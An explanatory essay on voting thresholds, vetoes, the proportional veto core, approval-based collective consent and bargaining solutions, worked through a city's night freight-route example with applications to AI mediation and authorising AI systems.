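An option can beat the status quo without being the best one. If each resident on the road lost 8 points, the full route would need 73 per cent support against no change and would pass with 80 per cent. But limited hours would have a larger total, 100 points to the full route's 80. Against limited hours, the full route would need 82 per cent support and would fail. An AI should compare an option with its closest rivals as well as with the status quo.

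The formula also assumes that everyone votes. Krishna and Morgan (2015), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, study large elections in which voting takes effort and people may stay home. Turnout then reflects how much people care, and a simple majority picks the option with the larger total. A two-thirds rule gives opponents' preferences four times the weight of supporters'. With the freight figures, this rule would block the full route, because four times 120 is more than 240. A city that runs a voluntary online poll and adds a high threshold may therefore count intensity twice. But tenants who work nights may not vote even when they have a lot to lose, so turnout may understate how much they care.

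### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what threshold a person would choose before she knew which side she would be on. Their answer balances external costs against decision-making costs. External costs are the losses she expects from decisions that go against her. They fall as the threshold rises and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then refuse anything that harms her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement, and they rise with the threshold.

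The best threshold minimizes the sum of external and decision-making costs. Suppose that s is the share of people who must agree, external costs are 100 × (1 − s)², and decision-making costs are 50 × s². The total is 37.5 when half must agree and 50 under unanimity. It is lowest, at 33.3, when two-thirds must agree.

Buchanan and Tullock expected decision-making costs to rise steeply near unanimity. If 60 people out of 100 have to agree and one demands too much, the others can turn to somebody else. If all 100 have to agree, nobody can be replaced, so each person can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement in exchange for her consent. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they argue that unanimity would be the best rule if decision-making costs were zero, since the people who gained could compensate those who lost.

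They also concluded that different decisions need different thresholds. A person might accept only near-unanimity for a decision that could take away someone's property or established rights. Their example is a zoning board that needs near-consensus among neighbouring owners before it changes the permitted use of a plot.

The calculation doesn't always favor a threshold between the extremes. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) shows that the result depends on the shapes of the two cost curves. Each extra vote may be easier to win than the last, because people are swayed by seeing others agree, and external costs may stay high until almost everyone has to consent. If both happen, the total cost is lowest at one end of the scale, either requiring unanimity or leaving the matter to private choice. If one cost rises exactly as fast as the other falls, every threshold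 is equally good. These cases are hypothetical, but they mean that users of the model can't assume it will favor a moderate supermajority.

An AI mediator could reduce the time people spend looking for acceptable terms, which on Buchanan and Tullock's account would be a reason to raise thresholds. But the mediator wouldn't remove the incentive to hold out. Their argument also assumes that people choose the rule without knowing their position, but the twenty residents already know which road they live on.

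### How supermajorities prevent cycles

With three or more options, majority votes can go round in a circle. Suppose 100 people divide into four equal camps with these rankings:

- A, B, C, D
- B, C, D, A
- C, D, A, B
- D, A, B, C

In a group choosing among four options, A beats B by 75 votes to 25, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A by the same margin. Whichever option the group chooses, three-quarters of its members would prefer another, and whoever sets the order of the votes can influence the result.

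A threshold above 75 per cent prevents a circle of four options in which each beats the next. If 100 people voted and each option beat the next with at least 76 votes, at most 24 people could oppose each step. At most 96 people could then oppose any of the four steps, so at least four people would have to agree with all of them. Their own rankings would be circular, which is impossible if they are consistent.

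MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, gives a general formula in which ruling out cycles among N options takes a threshold above 1 − 1/N. No fixed threshold short of unanimity is therefore safe for every number of options. The Nakamura number of a voting rule expresses the same limit, since a rule is safe from cycles only if there are fewer options than its Nakamura number. For 100 voters, that number is three under simple majority and five under a 76-vote rule.

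A lower threshold is enough when people's views are similar. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that a 64 per cent threshold eliminates all cycles under two conditions. Roughly, each person has an ideal policy and likes other policies less the further they are from it, and people's ideal policies cluster around a middle instead of forming separate camps. No rival can then win more than about 63.2 per cent of the vote against the average of the ideal policies. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) extends this result to more general conditions.

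The residents in the freight case form two separate camps, as do people in many disputes between a majority and an intense minority. The 64 per cent result is therefore least useful where an intense minority most needs protection. Preventing cycles can also entrench the status quo. In the example with the four camps, a 76-vote rule ends the cycle because no option can get enough votes to beat another, so the group keeps whatever it already has.

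### Vetoes for individuals, groups and rights

A veto lets a person or group exclude an option whatever the others want. Unanimity gives everyone a veto. In the freight case, it would exclude both the full route and limited hours, because the residents on the road lose under either, but it could allow the small route, from which everyone gains. But one of the eighty might refuse the small route in the hope of getting limited hours instead. Unanimity also lets someone who would lose a hundredth of a point stop a plan that would greatly benefit everyone else.

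Giving a veto to a named group limits this problem, and the sum rule can sometimes justify it. Barberà and Jackson describe a union of three countries, one of which tends to feel strongly when it opposes a change. The best rule lets that country block any change and otherwise follows the majority. They compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where a few countries hold vetoes. In the freight case, the eighty gain 240 points between them, so a veto for the twenty would give the same result as the sum rule if each of the twenty lost more than 12 points whenever they objected.

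In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member countries vote on laws, a minority of countries can block a law, and the rules don't fix in advance which countries those are. Most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Countries with more than 35 per cent of the population can therefore block a law, but only if there are at least four of them. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35 per cent but still need a fourth country. On taxation and most foreign policy, each country has a veto.

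Belgium's constitution does name its groups, dividing members of the House of Representatives into a Dutch and a French language group. If three-quarters of a group sign a motion declaring that a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities, the House suspends the bill. The cabinet, which has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers apart from the prime minister, then has 30 days to give its opinion, after which the House can vote. A group can use this "alarm-bell" procedure only once on the same bill. A similar rule for the road would let fifteen of the twenty residents suspend the plan for a month while officials, perhaps with the help of an AI mediator, looked for changes.

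Giving vetoes to groups named in advance leaves other people out. Belgium also has a small German-speaking community, which has no language group in the House and can't use the alarm bell procedure. A city that gave a veto to everyone on the freight road would have to decide whether to include a family whose bedroom overlooks it from a side street. A veto can instead depend on a group's size, so that any large enough group can use it without being named in the constitution.

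A constitutional right is a veto that one person can use without allies, by going to court. It protects only a particular interest. A constitutional right to quiet at night would stop the city from opening the road all night, but only if a court agreed that the right applied, and a supermajority can amend most constitutions. An AI should remove the options that a valid right or veto excludes before it adds up any gains, and tell officials why. It should still consider options that people have only objected to, even in angry letters.

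### When the status quo is what harms people

Vetoes and supermajorities protect the existing situation, which may be harming a minority. Suppose the full route is already open to lorries, and each of the twenty residents on the road loses 13 points. If the road were closed, the twenty would gain 260 points in total and the other eighty would lose 240. Under the formula, closing it would need 19 per cent in favour, and the twenty make up 20 per cent. A 75 per cent rule would require 75 votes. Such a rule protects the residents by making the route harder to open, but once the lorries are using it, the rule also makes it harder to close.

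One minority can also use its veto against another. Suppose five people elsewhere in the city rely on medical equipment that has to arrive at night and would gain 50 points each from limited hours. If the residents on the road had a veto, they could block the limited hours to avoid losing 1 point each.

For decades the United States Senate needed a two-thirds vote to end debate on a bill, and southern senators used the rule to block or weaken civil rights laws for Black Americans. The political scientist Anthony McGann has cited this history in arguing that majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rules do. A minority that loses under majority rule can overturn the decision later by joining a new majority, while under a supermajority rule it needs a supermajority. This argument works best where alliances shift. Majority rule does little to protect the twenty residents if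 the same eighty neighbours outvote them every year.

Defenders of vetoes can try to reduce the bias. A veto can expire after three years unless the group shows that the harm would still occur, which would require the city to consider new noise readings or quieter lorries. But a vulnerable group would then have to keep defending itself. The city could also make the night route expire unless its supporters win another vote.

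A veto that only delays a decision gives people time to propose changes without letting them stop it for good. Examples include Belgium's alarm bell and Britain's House of Lords, which can delay most bills from the elected House of Commons by about a year but can't block them permanently. Delay is less useful if the majority doesn't intend to reconsider, and it harms anyone who urgently needs the decision to take effect.

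A more radical solution removes the status quo's advantage. Schmitz and Tröger analyse weak majority rules, under which either of two options wins if it has enough support, and otherwise a coin toss decides. Suppose 55 people want one option and have 1 point each at stake, while 45 want the other and have 2 points each at stake. A majority vote satisfies preferences worth 55 points. A coin toss satisfies preferences worth 72.5 points on average, because it is equally likely to choose the option worth 55 and the one worth 90.

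Schmitz and Tröger prove that such a rule can improve everyone's prospects when people in a minority tend to have more at stake than people in the majority. If people's stakes are independent of one another, or tend to rise and fall together, simple majority rule remains the best of the rules that nobody can exploit. The result assumes that nobody knows in advance which option they will prefer, but in a city people already know whether they live beside the road. Officials would also find it hard to explain to either side why a coin had decided whether lorries could run at night.

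### Thresholds for authorising an AI system

Bachmann and colleagues propose that the people affected by an AI system set thresholds for its use before developers build it. These thresholds are requirements the system is tested against, such as a maximum error rate, not shares of a vote. They would be binding, so a system that failed to meet them couldn't go into use. The people affected could also refuse any use of AI for a task.

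Suppose the city wants an AI to summarise residents' letters. The residents would first choose a small set of measures, such as the share of objections that the summaries miss and whether the AI misses more objections from tenants than from owners. Bachmann and colleagues suggest voting methods that give different groups fair representation in this choice. The residents would then set a limit for each measure. If five people propose maximum miss rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 per cent, the average is 6.2 and the median is 3. If the last person says 90 instead, the average rises to 20.2 but the median stays at 3, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating if the median is used. Choosing the measures and the limits together, with guarantees of fairness, is still an open problem.

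The median has the same weakness as a majority vote. If the twenty residents on the road want a maximum of 1 per cent and the other eighty would accept 10, the median is 10. The city could instead require a limit that at least 90 of the 100 residents accept, here 1 per cent. By the threshold formula, a 90 per cent threshold makes sense if a less accurate system would harm each opponent about nine times as much as it would benefit each supporter.

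Someone has to choose that share, and people will disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about the system. Schmitz and Tröger describe an earlier paper in which Barberà and Jackson addressed this problem by looking for self-stable voting rules. A rule is self-stable if no rival could win enough votes under that rule to replace it. But a rule can be stable because it suits the people with the power to change it. Bachmann and colleagues recommend that a deliberative council with expert advisers settle how much weight each group should have.

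People may agree on the numbers a system must meet and still dispute whether the finished system has met them. Bachmann and colleagues allow for another collective decision on that question. They also want each use to be authorised separately. Permission to summarise letters about lorries wouldn't cover using the same model to rank applicants for housing, where its errors would harm different people.

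If the AI fails its test, the city will keep its existing method, which may be worse. Officials who read only a sample of letters may miss 15 per cent of the objections, so rejecting an AI for missing more than 1 per cent could keep a less accurate method in place. The city should test its existing method by the same measures, so that residents can compare the two before deciding whether to refuse the AI.

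## Blocking power in proportion to a group's size

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a veto that depends only on a group's size. Any group that rejects the same options can block a share of the options slightly smaller than its share of the population. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

Let n be the number of people and m the number of options. A group S blocks an option x if all its members prefer the same set of options B to x, and

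|B| / m > 1 − |S| / n

For example, 30 people out of 100 can block an option if all 30 prefer the same other options to it, and those options make up more than 70 per cent of the list.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) uses an example to show when such a rule makes sense. Sixty people rank three options in the order a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. The forty can block a, and everyone prefers b to c, so only b is left. If the options are presidents, a may still be the better choice, because most of the public would resist whatever b tried to do. If they are meeting times, b is better, because a would leave the hall half-empty. An arbitrator trying to end an armed conflict would also avoid a.

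### The freight example

With four options, a united group needs more than 25 per cent of the population to block its last choice, more than 50 per cent to block its third choice and more than 75 per cent to block its second. The table shows which options remain unblocked as the number of residents on the road changes.

| Residents on the road | Residents elsewhere | Options in the veto core |
|---|---|---|
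| 20 | 80 | Full night route |
| 25 | 75 | Full night route, limited hours |
| 30 | 70 | Limited hours |
| 50 | 50 | Limited hours, small route |
| 51 | 49 | Small route |

The original twenty residents on the road are too few to block the full route, while the other eighty can block everything else. At 75 to 25, the residents on the road are just too few to block the full route, and the others are just too few to block limited hours, so both options remain. Once 26 people live on the road, they can block the full route, and the city must choose limited hours. "No change" is always blocked, because everyone prefers the small route to it. The veto core therefore gives the status quo no advantage, unlike a supermajority rule.

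The rule protects large minorities from their worst outcomes but, like any rule based on rankings, ignores the size of the loss. Twenty residents can't block the full route however much they lose, but twenty-six can block it even if it is only a hundredth of a point worse for them than limited hours. With only two options, a group needs more than half the population to block one, so the veto core gives the same protection as a majority vote.

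The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the city adds two more versions of the small route, with different kinds of window. With six options, blocking the full route takes only more than a sixth of the population, so the twenty, who are a fifth, can block it. The eighty can no longer block limited hours, because that would take more than five-sixths. Limited hours wins, although nobody chose the new options.

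If the city instead offers three versions of the full route, starting at 10.00, 10.10 and 10.20, the twenty can block only the earliest and the eighty can block the latest, so the lorries start at 10.10. An official or an AI that writes the list can therefore decide the outcome without changing any votes. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) replaces the list with a probability distribution over possible statements, which matters when an AI can draft any number of them.

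Moulin proved that at least one option always survives. He also proved that any other rule with this guarantee, if it bases blocking power only on group size, leaves all the options that are in the proportional veto core, and perhaps others. His guarantee depends on requiring group members to prefer the same options to x. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a version in which each member must prefer enough options to x, but these can differ between members. Suppose one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. Each can block the option they rank last. In this version they can also block b together, because one prefers a to it and the other prefers c, so no option is left.

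### Voting by veto

In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller suggested a procedure for protecting individuals. Each person makes one proposal, and the group adds the status quo to the list. Each person then, in turn, strikes out the remaining option they like least. With three people there are four options, so one is left at the end.

Moulin adapted this idea to any number of people and options. In the freight case, each option starts with 100 tokens, one per resident. Each resident has four vetoes because there are four options. On her turn, a resident uses a veto to remove a token from the remaining option she likes least. An option drops out when it has no tokens left, and the last one to drop out wins.

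The twenty residents on the road have 80 vetoes and use them all on the full route, leaving it with 20 tokens. The other eighty have 320 vetoes and use 300 to eliminate the no-change option, the small route and limited hours, so only the full route remains. If thirty residents live on the road, they eliminate the full route and remove 20 tokens from limited hours. The other seventy eliminate the no-change option and the small route, which leaves them only 80 vetoes for limited hours, so that option lasts longest.

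This procedure always picks an option from the veto core, but which option it picks can depend on the order of turns. At 75 to 25, the full route wins if someone on the road casts the last veto, and limited hours wins if someone elsewhere does. Ianovski and Kondratev propose that everyone remove tokens at once and at the same speed. Here that gives a tie, which the city could break with the sum rule. Limited hours would then win by 87.5 points to 75.

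Such a second step will often be necessary. Ianovski and Kondratev show that if many people rank a few options at random, about half the options remain in the veto core on average. Real preferences are less random, but the veto core is still better at removing bad options than at finding the best one. It is practical to compute. Checking every possible group would take far too long for a city, but Ianovski and Kondratev found a method whose running time grows only moderately with the numbers of people and options.

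### What minority protection can cost everyone else

*k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) analyses a family of rules that differ in how much they protect minorities. Each person gives one token to each of her k favourite options and then casts k vetoes. If k equals the number of options, this is Moulin's procedure. If k is 1, each option starts with only its first-choice votes, and minorities get little protection. With 30 residents on the freight road, the full route wins when k is 1 or 2, and limited hours wins when k is 3 or 4.

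In general, k guarantees that an option can't win if more than 1/k of the people rank it last. The price is a weaker guarantee about overall welfare. Kizilkaya and Kempe represent people and options as points in a space, where people prefer options that are closer to them. They then compare the total distance from everyone to the winner with the total distance to the best option. In the worst case, this ratio, which they call metric distortion, is

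2 × min(k + 1, m) − 1

With four options, it is 3 when k is 1, 5 when k is 2, and 7 when k is 3 or 4. No rule that uses only rankings, without randomness, can guarantee less than 3.

A street with four meeting halls shows where the 7 comes from. Three people live next to hall D. A fourth lives a kilometre away, and halls A, B and C stand together a kilometre further on. Each of the first three people ranks a different one of the distant halls last, and the fourth ranks D last by a few metres. Each person is exactly a quarter of the group, so nobody can block a hall alone, and no larger group agrees enough to block one either, so all four halls are in the veto core. The four people would travel a total of 1 kilometre to meet at D and 7 kilometres to meet at A. D wins when k equals 1.

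This is a worst case, and protecting a minority doesn't always reduce welfare. With 30 people on the freight road, raising k from 2 to 3 replaces the full route with limited hours, and total gains rise from 30 points to 75. A higher k also doesn't always help the person who is worst off. Kizilkaya and Kempe also apply the ratio to the distance between the winner and the person furthest from it, and the worst case is 3 for every k. They leave open why greater minority protection doesn't improve this measure.

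### Three reasons to withhold consent

Rankings don't show which options people can accept, so the veto core can contain only an option that nobody accepts. Suppose three people rank options A, B, C and D. Each person accepts two of A, B and C and ranks the other last, and each has a different last choice. All three rank D third, but none of them accepts it. As a third of the group, each person can block her last choice, which leaves only D in the veto core.

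In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) address this problem by asking people which options they approve of as well as which they prefer. They study "collective consent", a decision about which options are acceptable to society. All, some or none of the options may pass, and someone later chooses among those that do. An AI developer could use this approach to decide which answers a chatbot may give, or a city could use it to decide which freight plans to consider.

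Dong and colleagues give three reasons for excluding an option: too few people approve it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available. A majority threshold addresses the first by excluding any option that fewer than half the people approve. For the second, they define the disapproval veto core, which uses Moulin's formula but lets people help block only options they disapprove of. This prevents someone from blocking an acceptable option to get one she likes more. The restriction can only reduce blocking, so option D still survives.

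Their approval-weighted veto core compares the group that wants to block an option with the number of people who approve it. If a(x) people approve x, a group S of people who disapprove of it can block it when

|S| / a(x) > 1 − |B| / m

They also exclude any option that nobody approves. A group of s people out of n, up to half the population, can then always block a share s/(n − s) of the options. Ten people in 100 can block about 11 per cent of the options, close to their share of the population, while forty can block about 67 per cent. If more than half the people disapprove of an option, they can always block it, so every option that passes has the approval of at least half.

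Suppose the residents in the freight case approve any option that leaves them no worse off than now. The eighty approve all four options, and the twenty approve only the small route and no change. Under the disapproval veto core, blocking the full route takes 26 people on the road, and blocking limited hours takes 51. Under the approval-weighted version, those numbers fall to 21 and 34. The original twenty still fall just short of blocking the full route, because they equal exactly a quarter of the eighty who approve it.

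Another advantage of the approval-weighted version is that newcomers can't help an option pass by disapproving of it. Suppose 26 of 100 residents block the full route under the disapproval veto core, and five newcomers then join the vote. They also disapprove of the full route, but they rank no change last. The 26 are now less than a quarter of the 105 voters, and the newcomers don't share all their preferences, so the full route passes. This can't happen under the approval-weighted version, because newcomers who disapprove don't add to the number who approve.

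This extra blocking power can mean that nothing passes. In the example with options A to D, each person can still block her last choice, and nobody approves D. A city in that position needs a rule for what happens next. If it keeps the status quo by default, people who prefer it have a reason to block everything else.

For the third reason, Dong and colleagues compare options in pairs, using approvals first and then people's preferences among the options they disapprove of. If at least one option has everyone's approval, only options with unanimous approval pass. In the freight case, those are the small route and no change. The full route and limited hours fail because some people disapprove of them, however much the other eighty would gain. Even one resident with a trivial complaint could block an option this way.

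### Tracing an exclusion to a group

When the veto rules exclude an option, officials can identify at least one group responsible, which Dong and colleagues call a witness. Suppose 21 people live on the freight road. A report could state that all 21 disapprove of the full route and prefer the other three options. It could add that the group is 26.6 per cent as large as the group of 79 people who approve of the route, and that the rule requires more than 25 per cent. Anyone with the ballots could check the calculation.

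Dong and colleagues also prove that any rule that identifies the groups responsible for each exclusion and meets four conditions must exclude at least the options that the disapproval veto core excludes. One condition is that a united minority facing a majority with opposite preferences must be able to block the options it likes least, in proportion to its size. Another is that whether a group can block an option must depend only on its own members' ballots.

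Identifying the group that blocked an option explains who stopped it, but not why. The city should also publish the group's written objections, such as broken sleep or cracked walls, so that officials can try to address them. It can give the group's size and reasons without names, since neighbours might put pressure on people who blocked a popular plan. Dong and colleagues leave it to later work to build software that writes such explanations and to test whether people find them convincing.

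### Experiments on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI released in January 2026. For CoVal, about 1,000 people from 19 countries each ranked four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. A language model wrote the answers to reflect different points of view. People could also mark an answer as unacceptable, and they rated and wrote criteria for a good answer.

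OpenAI published all the usable criteria, about 15,000 for 986 prompts, and a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per prompt. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted the answer to include Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short version contains neither request. Yet scores based on the short version agreed with the crowd's average ranking on 76 per cent of pairs of answers, compared with 75 per cent for the full version. Agreement with an average ranking is therefore a poor test of whether a summary has kept minority views. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

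The other data came from nine surveys about political elections, 600 computer-generated elections, a survey on who should receive donated kidneys, and the Moral Machine. The table shows how many times a rule let through at least one option it arguably should have excluded.

| Data | Cases | Majority threshold: option that a minority could block under the disapproval veto core | Disapproval veto core: option that fewer than half approved |
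|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Computer-generated | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted version made neither mistake in any case, and Dong and colleagues had already proved that it can't make either. The experiments are more useful for showing how often the simpler rules fail. They also suggest that the extra protection needn't exclude many more options, because the approval-weighted version allowed roughly as many as the majority threshold did.

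Dong and colleagues also tested a rule related to the sum rule. It accepts an option if the option's average utility is at least as high as the average level people require for approval. The rule accepted options that a minority could block in 12 CoVal cases and 27 kidney cases. In 41 kidney cases, it accepted an option that fewer than half of people approved.

These failure rates may not carry over to real decisions. Each kidney case used 100 imaginary patients with random characteristics, and a formula calculated how 301 people would judge those patients, based on the weights these people gave to recipients' features. The Moral Machine cases treated each of 137 countries as a single voter and used random policies. In the political surveys, many people ranked only their favourite candidates, which makes it hard to tell what they most wanted to avoid.

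The CoVal answers come from real people, but Dong and colleagues assumed that participants approved every answer they hadn't marked as unacceptable. Marking was optional, so the data may overstate approval. They also left out prompts where nobody marked an answer, so the 319 cases over-represent disputes. Prompts averaged about 17 people each, so five could be enough to block an answer. None of the datasets comes from a group that had to live with the result, as the residents on the freight road would.

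### Strategic voting

Dong and colleagues assume that people vote honestly and leave open what happens if they don't. In the freight case, dishonest votes would change the result. When the residents give honest approvals, the rule that combines all three reasons leaves two options, the small route and no change. If the eighty pretend to approve only the full route, nobody approves limited hours, and only twenty people approve each of the other two options. The twenty still can't block the full route, so the eighty's favourite is the only option that passes.

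More is known about rules that use only rankings. Under Mueller's voting by veto, honesty isn't always the best strategy, but Ianovski and Kondratev note that equally sophisticated voters can be expected to reach the same result as honest ones. They also study a voter who judges the veto core by its worst option. If she knows how everyone else has voted, a computer can quickly find a false ranking that would help her, if one exists. An AI agent filling in her ballot could do the same, so the city should at least keep the ballots secret until voting closes.

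### Groups that are only nearly united

The freight example assumes that everyone on the road has the same ranking, which is unlikely. Suppose one of the 26 people living there drives a lorry and ranks no change last and the full route third. The 26 now agree only that limited hours and the small route are better than the full route, so they would need more than half the population to block it. The other 25 can't block it without her, because they are exactly a quarter of the population and need more than a quarter. In general, each additional option that any member ranks below the one the group wants to block raises the share the group needs by 1/m, or 25 percentage points here.

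Similar problems arise when a city has to choose several options. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto core to this setting by letting groups partly veto sets of options. Suppose the city will fund four projects and 45 of its 100 residents rank the same three noise measures above everything else. An older principle entitles a group of more than 40 such residents to two of the four projects. But if just one of the 45 ranks a playground above one of the noise measures, the principle guarantees the group nothing. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, show how much influence a group can keep when its members don't quite agree.

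Micha and Kizilkaya prove that the city can always guarantee the group at least one place in this case. Each outside project that disrupts the group's agreement reduces the guarantee by at most one place, and no smaller reduction would work in every case. The number of people who disagree doesn't matter, so if ten of the 45 prefer the same playground, the guarantee still falls by only one place. If another member prefers a cycle lane, the guarantee falls to zero.

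Micha and Kizilkaya also apply the veto core to complete rankings, such as an AI's list of priorities for repairs. Checking options one at a time can miss a group's shared objection to several of them. In their example, two out of five people rank b and d below a and c, but disagree about which of b and d is worse. A ranking that starts with b and d passes this test because one of the two people prefers b to d and the other prefers d to b. Yet b and d fill the top two places even though two-fifths of the voters rank both at the bottom. Micha and Kizilkaya therefore also limit how many of the options that a group jointly opposes can appear near the top.

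A computer can fairly quickly build a ranking that meets this stronger requirement. Checking whether someone else's ranking meets it can be much harder, and no known method is fast in every case. Micha and Kizilkaya define a stricter version of their guarantee for nearly united groups that is quick both to satisfy and to check. A city that publishes an AI's priorities should prefer the stricter version so that residents can verify the result themselves.

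## Bargaining and compensation

A veto can stop a plan, but it doesn't settle what the two sides should do instead. Bargaining theory is about what the parties would agree to, given what each of them gets if they fail to agree. Economists call the outcome without an agreement the disagreement point. In the freight case it could be the status quo, with each party's payoff there counted as zero.

The mathematician John Nash set out the bargaining problem in 1950. In the notation used here, uᵢ is what party i gets from an agreement, dᵢ is what it gets without one, and bᵢ is the most it could get. The three best-known solutions each maximise a different quantity.

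| Solution | What it maximises | Axiom that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The product (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … | Removing an option that lost never changes the result |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The smallest value of (uᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ) | New options never hurt a party if they leave the other party's best outcome unchanged |
| Egalitarian | The smallest value of uᵢ − dᵢ | New options never hurt any party |

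*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) compares the axioms behind these solutions. With two parties, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share three of them. Under both solutions, no other agreement would be better for one party without being worse for the other, parties in identical positions get the same, and multiplying one party's figures by a constant doesn't change the agreement.

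Because the Nash solution is scale invariant, the city doesn't have to compare one resident's points with another's. Doubling one resident's gains doubles the Nash product for every agreement, so the same agreement still has the highest product. The drawback is that a resident with ten times as much at stake as her neighbour gets no extra weight. The egalitarian solution isn't scale invariant, so it requires a common scale for measuring residents' gains.

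The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ when a new option appears. Suppose two neighbourhoods can choose a plan that gives the north 100 points and the south nothing, one that does the reverse, or one that gives each 75. They can also draw lots between plans. Both solutions give each neighbourhood 75. Then an engineer finds a plan that gives the north 100 and the south 70. This plan is the new Nash solution, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so the south loses 5 points even though there is now more to share. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses a lottery that gives each neighbourhood about 77 on average.

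Han and colleagues note that no solution can satisfy all four of the Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms when there are more than two parties. The usual remedy maximises the smallest fraction first, then the second smallest, and so on, and accepts a weaker axiom about new options.

### The freight case as a bargain

If the disagreement point is no change, the small route is the only one of the four options that leaves everyone better off. The residents on the road would refuse the full route and limited hours because they lose under both. The small route is therefore the outcome under all three solutions. Its Nash product for the two groups is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

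In bargaining theory, the parties can usually mix options as well. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both require a convex set of outcomes, meaning that any average of two possible outcomes is also possible. Lotteries provide those averages. If the city picks limited hours with probability q and the small route otherwise, each of the 80 expects to gain 0.8 + 0.7q and each of the 20 expects to gain 0.5 − 1.5q.

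The best the 20 can hope for is 0.5. The best the 80 can get without pushing the 20 below zero is 1.033, when q is one-third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both groups the same fraction of their best, which happens when

(0.8 + 0.7q) / 1.033 = (0.5 − 1.5q) / 0.5

This gives q ≈ 0.06, so limited hours has a probability of about 6 per cent and each group gets 82 per cent of its best outcome. The Nash solution for two groups and the egalitarian solution both still give the small route a probability of 1.

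The 6 per cent depends on how we define a party's best outcome. Han and colleagues define it as what the party would get if everyone else's interests were ignored. For the 80, that is the 3 points they would get from the full route, which raises q to about 23 per cent. If the city then removes the full route from the list, q falls to about 13 per cent, even though the full route had no chance of winning.

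A lottery also exposes the residents on the road to a real loss if it selects limited hours. The city could instead use limited hours on about 22 nights a year and the small route on the others, if the gains and losses build up evenly from night to night.

### Two bargainers or a hundred

Treating the residents as 100 bargainers instead of two groups changes the Nash solution. The product is now

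(0.8 + 0.7q)⁸⁰ × (0.5 − 1.5q)²⁰

and it is largest when q is about 3.8 per cent. Numbers therefore count, but only up to a point. However many people live across town, q never exceeds one-third, because beyond that the residents on the road would be worse off than with no agreement. The sum rule has no such floor. The other two solutions don't change, because they depend on the smallest gain or fraction and not on how many people share it.

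It is better to model the residents as a hundred separate bargainers if each can refuse the deal, and as two if each side negotiates through a representative. The designer of an AI that calculates a bargain on people's behalf has to choose between these models, and the choice matters more when the deal involves payments.

### Paying the people who lose

Suppose the city opens the full route and gives each of the 20 compensation worth 6.5 points, paid for by the other 80. The compensation totals 130 points, or 1.625 from each of the 80, who keep 1.375 of their 3 points. Each of the 20 ends up with 0.5, the same as under the small route, and the 80 do better than under the small route. This is possible because the full route has the largest total, 120 points, and payments let the residents share it.

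The 20 need a payment of at least 6.5 to be as well off as they would be with the small route. The bargaining solutions give them more. If 100 individuals bargain, all three solutions divide the 120 points equally. If two groups bargain, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each group 60 points.

| Agreement | Payment to each of the 20 | Each of the 80 gains | Each of the 20 gains |
|---|---|---|---|
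| Small route | None | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Full route, smallest payment | 6.5 | 1.375 | 0.5 |
| Full route, 100 bargainers | 7.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Full route, two bargainers | 9 | 0.75 | 3 |

Whoever defines the groups can move a lot of money. With two groups bargaining, each of the 80 people does slightly worse than under the small route. If the ten tenants and ten owners on the road then declare themselves separate groups, each of the three groups gets 40 points, and each person on the road gains 4.

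A deal that needs particular people's consent also gives those people power. *Links Are Not Enough* (Uchiyama, 2026) models countries negotiating to make their trade agreements consistent with one another. If some countries are indispensable and all are patient, the indispensable ones split the whole surplus and the others get nothing. In data on 80 economies, the best achievable score on Uchiyama's measure of consistency was 0.97. It was still 0.97 without Germany or France, but only 0.08 without Ukraine or Costa Rica. In the city, the owner of the only yard where lorries can turn round might demand most of the 120 points even though she would lose almost nothing.

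### The Kaldor–Hicks test

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that doesn't require anyone's consent. A change passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off. In a switch from the small route to the full route, the 80 gain a total of 176 points and the 20 lose a total of 130, so the switch passes.

The test is flawed because nobody has to pay the compensation. The city can open the road, point out that the 80 could have compensated the 20, and leave each of the 20 with a loss of 6. If points convert into money at the same rate for everyone, the test gives the same answer as the sum rule. A defender can reply that the losses will even out over a city's many decisions, but they won't if the same street loses each time.

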